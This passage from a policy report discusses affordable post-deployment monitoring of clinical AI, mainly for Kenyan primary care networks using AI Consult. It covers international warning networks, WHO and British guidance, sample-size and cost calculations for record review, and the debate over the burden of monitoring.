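Each alert should also name the underlying model and version, where the developer will disclose them, and describe the input that produces the fault, so that other countries can test their own tools. Suppose British hospitals discover that a language model regularly misreads children's breathing rates. If the alert named only the British product, a Zambian clinic using a different product built on the same model would not know that the warning might apply to it.

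HealthAI's public description of the network doesn't specify what a member must do when it receives an alert. The membership agreement may specify this, but HealthAI shares it with governments during the application process, and clinics and patients can't check what their government has promised.

A strict duty to suspend the product would be unwise because a first alarm can greatly overestimate a risk, as the one about dolutegravir did. But with no duty at all, a ministry could leave an alert unread. A reasonable minimum would be to require each member to find out within a few days whether anyone in the country uses the product, tell those users, and report back to the network. Even a regulator with no power over software could do that.

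### Who pays for the network

HealthAI's funders include the governments of Norway, Singapore and the United Kingdom, a Canadian public research funder, two foundations, and three companies: Merck KGaA, Johnson & Johnson and Amazon Web Services. The annual report lists the funders but not the amount each gives.

The mix of funders makes it less likely that any one of them controls the network, but some have an interest in what it reports. Johnson & Johnson sells medical devices, and Amazon rents out computing for AI. Singapore is a funder and a member, and the head of its regulator chairs HealthAI's council of funders. The council is advisory, and its chair has no vote on HealthAI's board. HealthAI could reduce the remaining doubts about funders' influence by letting member regulators issue alerts without its approval and by publishing every alert.

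Capacity is a more immediate problem. In 2025, HealthAI had 18 staff to support ten countries, build the warning system and a public directory of AI tools, and develop a guide to regulation. It hoped to add five more countries in 2026. It also aimed to secure its entire 2027 budget by the end of that year, so the money to test the warning system was not yet certain when HealthAI published its plans.

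### WHO and the African Medicines Agency

WHO has published guidance on the ethics of AI for health (2021) and on its regulation (2023). According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the regulatory guidance emphasises a clearly stated intended use, testing on representative data from outside the developer's own dataset, and stronger monitoring after launch. A regulator could copy these into its own requirements at almost no cost. But WHO can't force developers to comply, and it doesn't test products itself. Abulibdeh and colleagues want WHO to require local validation before tools cross borders, but it could do this only through rules that countries agreed to enforce.

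The African Medicines Agency could eventually do more of the oversight itself. The African Union adopted the treaty creating it in 2019, and it began full operations in October 2025. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo write that its task is to harmonise regulation, support local drug production and make the region's regulation more self-reliant. They put the cost of its first five years at $100 million and note that it will need lasting funding.

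The agency's representative, Delese Mimi Darko, gave a keynote speech at HealthAI's Nairobi forum. But the agency would have to balance monitoring software against its work on medicines, and a shared group of AI assessors is still only a possibility. Such a group would make sense because few African countries can afford their own specialist in language models, while 20 countries could share three or four. Each country would still have to decide whether to act on the specialists' advice.

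### Britain's commission

Britain has been rewriting its own rules. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes recommendations in three areas: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. The first area includes oversight after approval, which a country relying on British decisions would need. The second matters too, because a regulator cannot monitor a tool without help from the hospitals that use it.

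The commission advises the MHRA and can't change the law by itself. Its members include clinicians, patient advocates, people from Google and Microsoft, and HealthAI's chief executive. It drew mainly on evidence from the United Kingdom, where most patients use one publicly funded health service. A country with many private clinics and few electronic records could adopt the principles but would need to carry them out differently.

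Britain's monitoring could still help other countries directly if the MHRA published the faults it found, with version numbers, in a form anyone could search. Countries outside HealthAI's network, such as Kenya, could then use the findings too.

### What a small regulator could use now

| Output | Status in late 2026 | Direct use for a small regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American recalls and European safety notices | Public | Check for products in local use |
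| WHO guidance on AI | Public | Take wording for rules and for questions to developers |
| British commission's report | Public | Compare with draft national rules |
| HealthAI's assessments and training | For members, with some open courses | Find gaps and train staff |
| HealthAI's directory of registered tools | Launch planned for 2026 | See which countries have registered a product |
| HealthAI's Early Warning System | Testing planned for early 2027 | None yet |
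| African Medicines Agency | Operating since October 2025 | Ask for joint reviews of widely used tools |

Foreign recalls and safety notices are probably the most useful of these today. One staff member could search them every month, and a recall is a specific finding about a specific product. But the regulator would need a list of the AI tools that local clinics use, and few countries keep one.

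Borrowed oversight would still not cover home-grown tools. If Penda's software spread to clinics in Rwanda or Zambia, regulators there might ask Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board for its assessment, but the board would have none to share.

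## What would an affordable monitoring system include?

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board could start with a much smaller system than the American or British ones. In 2010, WHO and the Global Fund published five minimum requirements for a national medicine safety system. WHO repeats them in its manual of pharmacovigilance indicators, and each has a fairly close counterpart for clinical AI.

| WHO's minimum for medicines | Counterpart for clinical AI |
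| --- | --- |
| A national centre with at least one full-time employee, stable basic funding and a clear mandate | One full-time person at the same centre, with a written mandate that covers software |
| A national reporting system with a standard form | The same form, with fields for the tool, its version and the place of earlier care |
| A national database of reports | The same database, plus a list of the tools in use |
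| An advisory committee that can help assess causes, investigate cases and handle a crisis | The same committee, plus a primary care clinician and someone who can re-run the software |
| A plan for routine and emergency communication | A contact at every deployer who can pass on a warning the same day |

A country could add most of this to its existing system for monitoring medicines. The salary may be the hardest part, but there is a precedent for getting donors to pay. According to a WHO presentation, countries were directed to include pharmacovigilance in their funding proposals to the Global Fund. The Global Fund already pays for tuberculosis screening with AI, so it could ask countries to include AI monitoring in their proposals too.

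WHO's minimum leaves out two things that clinical AI needs. It doesn't require a denominator (a count of how many people used the product), although WHO lists information on drug use among the functions of a full system. The omission is understandable for medicines, because somebody has to work out how many people took each one, but software can count its own consultations. The minimum also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a product's use. Every deployer of clinical AI should name a person who can switch the tool off.

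### Procedures from London and Moscow

Two published procedures describe the everyday work in more detail. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) is guidance for British hospitals that use AI to interpret medical images. It recommends that they list their AI tools, decide what to monitor, collect data and act on problems. In *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device*, Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues (2022) describe a method they tried out on imaging software in Moscow.

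| Task | Royal College of Radiologists | Moscow method | What a poorer system may lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assign responsibility | A named person reports to the clinical director | The developer writes a monitoring plan | Little, if the person has time for the work |
| Identify the tool | A list with the company, product, version and installation dates | The name and version on every result | Little |
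| Collect complaints | The hospital's incident system and the national regulator | Reports and surveys of users | A regulator that reads the reports |
| Check for technical faults | Supplier's figures on speed and failures | Experts check a sample weekly or monthly | A few hours of expert time |
| Check accuracy | Comparison with laboratory results, patient outcomes or radiologists' reports | A test on local images that specialists have labelled | Outcome data and specialists |
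| Fix the problem | Staff meetings and work with the supplier | The developer improves the software | A supplier that responds |

The Moscow check for technical faults would be the easiest part to copy. Experts look for 12 kinds of fault, such as a missing result, two contradictory interpretations or a mark outside the organ in question. No more than 10% of the sample may have a fault. In autumn 2021 an average of 13% did, and over half of the faults were either findings without an interpretation or marks in the wrong place. Experts can spot both without following up patients. Faults became less common as developers improved the software, although the paper is unclear about whether they fell to 5% or by 5%.

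For AI Consult, a similar list could include notes that received no response, responses that arrived after the patient had left, and results without a version number. Software could check for all three every night. But a tool can pass these checks and still give dangerous advice, so somebody has to review the advice too.

Testing accuracy is harder to do cheaply. Zinchenko and colleagues started with 1,536 examinations from 18 models of X-ray machine, had radiologists check the labels, and removed disputed images. Removing those images probably made the software look more accurate than it would be in practice. The College prefers to compare the software's output with laboratory results or what happened to the patient, which a clinic like Penda's seldom learns.

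Even in Britain, some hospitals lack the software for automatic audits. The College says that targeted manual review can give them equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. The assurance is not fully equivalent, because a small sample gives a less precise answer, but a Kenyan clinic network could realistically do manual review. The network would have to adapt the College's guidance, which does not cover tools built on large language models. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software, but a physician who reviews AI Consult's advice has only the officer's note.

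### A design for 16 clinics

In mid-2024, Penda had 16 clinics and about 26,000 consultations a month. A network of that size using one tool like AI Consult would need a register of tools, logs, one route for reports, a monthly review of records and a person who can switch the tool off.

The register could be a single spreadsheet. The College's list has five fields: the company, the product, the current version, the year the hospital first installed the tool and the year it installed that version. For software that changes every few weeks, the network should record exact dates instead of years. It should also record which clinics use the tool and which patients it is meant for.

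The logs would contain each note, the advice, the version and the officer's response, and would provide the denominator for calculating rates. Once a week, somebody should compare the people who used the tool with the list of authorised users, which would catch a configuration error like the one in the AI Consult trial.

Staff, patients and nearby hospitals would all report to one person, through a button in the record or a single telephone number. A month without reports would not prove that the tool was safe.

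Every month, physicians would read 200 records drawn at random. If they found harmful advice in 7.8% of them, the rate in the Kenyan record review, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.078 × 0.922 ÷ 200) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

The true rate would then probably be between about 4% and 11.5%. If each record took ten minutes, reading them all would take 33 hours. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many records.

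| Records read | Margin of error | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.4 points | 8 hours |
| 200 | 3.7 points | 33 hours |
| 800 | 1.9 points | 133 hours |
| 2,400 (200 a month for a year) | 1.1 points | 400 hours |

These margins are somewhat too narrow, because they assume independent records and equally strict reviewers. A design effect of 2, which Agweyu and colleagues allowed for when planning their record review, would widen the margin for 200 records to 5.3 points.

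A sample of 200 can reveal a large problem but not a small or rare one. If the rate of harmful advice doubled from one month to the next, comparing the two months would detect the rise about 70% of the time. A control chart would do better by adding up evidence over several months. But a fault in one consultation in 1,000 would affect 26 patients a month, and in four months out of five the sample would include none of them. The network would have to rely on reports and fixed test cases to find such a fault.

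It would be better to read 50 records a week than 200 at the end of the month. If a child with fast breathing got a green tick on Tuesday and a physician notices that week, somebody can still phone the mother on Friday. If 7.8% of records contain harmful advice, reviewers would find about 16 cases a month. About 2,000 patients across the network would have received such advice, so the review would directly help very few of them. Its main purpose is to find faults that the network can fix for everyone.

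The person who can switch the tool off needs a deputy, since clinics like Penda's are open day and night. Both should practise switching it off on a quiet evening.

### What the design would cost

Agweyu and colleagues put the model fees in the AI Consult trial at four cents per patient. That is $1,040 a month for 26,000 consultations. The tool's first version cost about half a cent per consultation. Neither figure includes engineering, data storage or monitoring.

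Having a second physician check the 16 or so records with harmful advice would bring the reading time to 36 hours. We assume that a coordinator also spends 40 hours a month on the register, the reports and calls to patients, and that reading and coordinating each cost $15 an hour.

| Item | Monthly amount | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fees | 26,000 consultations at 4 cents | $1,040 |
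| Physicians' reading | 36 hours | $540 |
| Coordinator | 40 hours | $600 |

Monitoring would then cost $1,140 a month, or about 4.4 cents per consultation. That is slightly more than the model itself costs, but only because the model is so cheap. For comparison, Agweyu and colleagues cite estimates that people in poorer countries are willing to pay 20 to 50 cents for a rapid malaria test. Penda already audits its clinicians' work regularly, so some of the reading could replace existing reviews.

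The tool may save enough to cover both costs. In the trial, antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient when the officer had AI Consult (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), which would come to $3,900 a month. But the analysis was unplanned, and the savings may go to patients or insurers rather than to the clinics that pay the reviewers.

Monitoring would cost small networks much more per consultation. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many records the physicians read, not on how many patients the clinics see. A network with two clinics would still need physicians to read about 200 records a month for the same precision. Their time would cost about 17 cents per consultation, compared with two cents for the larger network. Small networks that use the same version of a tool should therefore share one review.

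### A rural clinic with paper records

AI Consult works inside Penda's electronic records, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to rural or public clinics. In a clinic with paper records, an officer would probably have to write the note by hand and then type a summary into a phone or tablet. When patients are waiting, the summary is likely to be short, and the advice will be worse if the summary leaves out something important.

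The device can store what the officer typed and what the tool answered, then upload both when it has a connection, so officers shouldn't have to copy the advice by hand. The clinic's patient register could have an extra column where the officer writes G, Y or R for the colour, or a dash if the tool was off or did not load. The dashes matter because poor internet connections have limited the usefulness of AI in other low-income settings. A monthly count of the column would provide the denominator.

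Record review would have to cover a whole district. A supervisor who already visits 20 clinics could photograph ten pages of notes at each one every month, with the patients' names covered, and send them to a physician along with the device's advice. That would give the physician 200 records a month, enough to judge the tool across the district but not in any one clinic. Some notes may be too brief for the physician to judge, and the supervisor should count those cases separately instead of treating them as safe.

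Officers without a computer could report problems by telephone, by text message or on the paper form for drug reactions. Follow-up may be somewhat easier than in Nairobi. If another clinic is far away, a mother whose child gets worse is more likely to return to the same clinic, and its register would show the second visit.

Switching the tool off is simple if the model runs on a remote server, but if it runs on the device, a clinic without a connection could keep using a faulty version for weeks. A tool that runs on the device should therefore stop giving advice when it has not contacted the network for a set number of days, and the officer should have a printed guideline to use instead. A tool that can't store its advice is a poor choice for a paper-based clinic, because nobody could later find out what it had recommended.

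### Loosening oversight in stages

A network could check a new tool closely at first and less often as evidence accumulates. For example, if an AI system prescribed acne treatments without a doctor's visit, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The idea is sensible, but these numbers suit a low-risk treatment. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000, by the rule of three. That rate may be acceptable for acne, particularly if the system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, but it would be much too high for missed pneumonia in small children.

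A large clinic network would also go through the stages too quickly. With 26,000 consultations a month, it would reach 500 patients on the first day. It could start in one clinic instead, where reaching 500 patients would take about nine days. A physician would need roughly nine hours to read one day's records from that clinic, which is feasible for a week or two but not for long.

The network could first run a new version of AI Consult in one clinic without showing officers its advice. If physicians found no serious fault in the first 100 records, officers there could start to see the advice, and a physician would read every record the next day. After two weeks the other clinics could follow, with physicians reading the usual 200 records a month.

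Oversight should also tighten again after a major update or a rise in errors. An updated tool should go back to one clinic, because the earlier records describe different software. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, software and radiologists disagree about a collapsed lung in 3% of cases, then in 8% two audits later. The hospital reviews those cases and monitors the tool more closely until staff understand the cause.

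### The dispute over burden

Agweyu and colleagues think continuous monitoring should be standard, but doubt that developers and deployers will accept the "additional burden" unless a regulator requires it. However, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from an American policy institute, that badly designed rules can delay lifesaving devices and add costs where a tool poses little danger. They also fear that expensive monitoring would favour rich hospitals.

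This concern is particularly serious where ordinary care is poor. An article in Devex describes an "extraordinary burden of preventable death and preventable error" in African primary care. At Penda, physicians saw a severe or life-threatening risk in 9% of the notes officers had written before asking for advice. The trial's best estimate is that AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. At that rate, each month of delay would mean about 130 more failures in a network with 26,000 consultations a month.

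But the trial's data are compatible with the tool preventing about 340 failures a month, causing 26, or anything in between, so nobody knows whether a delay would harm patients overall. Coleman and Pencina also don't measure how long monitoring delays a tool. The monthly review of 200 records would not delay the tool, because the review begins when officers start using it. Approval before launch is more likely to cause a delay.

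Monitoring could do more harm by taking up officers' time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. If monitoring added one minute to every consultation, the network would lose 433 hours a month, 12 times the hours the physicians would spend reading records. The system should therefore collect data automatically and ask officers to write something only when they notice a problem.

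Supporters of monitoring worry that one error can spread to many clinics. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who took no part in the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active". If about 100 officers share the 26,000 monthly consultations, an officer who misunderstands a guideline can affect roughly 260 patients a month, while a mistake in the tool's instructions could affect all 26,000.

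The Royal College of Radiologists gives two examples of how suddenly this can happen. After a routine upgrade to a mammography system, AI software began to flag nearly half of all examinations, three times as many as before. In the other, an update to software that measures lung nodules changed the number of nodules it found in 80% of the scans that staff rechecked. For about 20% of patients, the measured sizes changed enough to alter their follow-up care.

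These cases show that a single change can affect a large share of patients and that simple checks can reveal it. They don't show how many patients monitoring saves from injury, since the College reports no injuries in either case. In Moscow, faults became less common during monitoring, but there was no comparison group, and developers might have fixed many of them anyway.

The evidence on both sides is therefore incomplete, but cheap monitoring seems worth having. It would cost a large network a few cents per consultation, and an unnoticed fault could affect thousands of patients in a month. The case for expensive monitoring of every tool is much weaker.

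### Monitoring the riskiest uses

Coleman and Pencina propose that hospitals rely on their existing safety reports for most AI tools, and add monitoring only where a tool could cause serious harm and might give different answers to the same question. For tools that continue to learn from new data, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests after one, three, six and twelve months, and then every year. Tools that are unpredictable by design, including those built on large language models, would need continuous monitoring of their errors.

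AI Consult would therefore get the closest monitoring, so this approach would save Penda little work. It would save work on simpler products, such as software that schedules appointments. A fixed timetable would also suit a tool that changes often poorly. If an update arrived in the seventh month, the next test would be five months away. Zinchenko and colleagues cite American figures in which software changes caused 79% of the software errors found after registration, which is a good reason to test after every update.

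Unpredictability is also a questionable way to choose which tools to monitor, because a predictable tool can be wrong every time. ePOCT+ follows fixed rules, so it would probably need no extra monitoring under this proposal, despite the possible rise in serious outcomes in Rwanda. Better criteria would be how badly a mistake could hurt a patient, how many patients the tool reaches and how recently it has changed.

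Coleman and Pencina would make participation voluntary. They expect manufacturers to join partly out of fear of lawsuits. That fear is less likely to motivate manufacturers in Kenya, where it is unclear who is responsible for bad AI advice. A funder or a contract would have to require monitoring until the law does.

The 16-clinic network could target its review by reading another 50 records a month from children under five who had a worrying vital sign and a green tick. This would take about eight hours. A random sample of 200 would include only about 48 children under five, most of them probably with minor illnesses.

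The network should keep the random sample, because harm can come from a use that nobody thought to monitor. The College describes a hypothetical hospital where software moves urgent brain scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but only for adults. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours because the radiographer, who had noticed the bleeding, assumed that the software would flag it. The hospital then keeps the software for adults and moves every child's scan to the top of the list.
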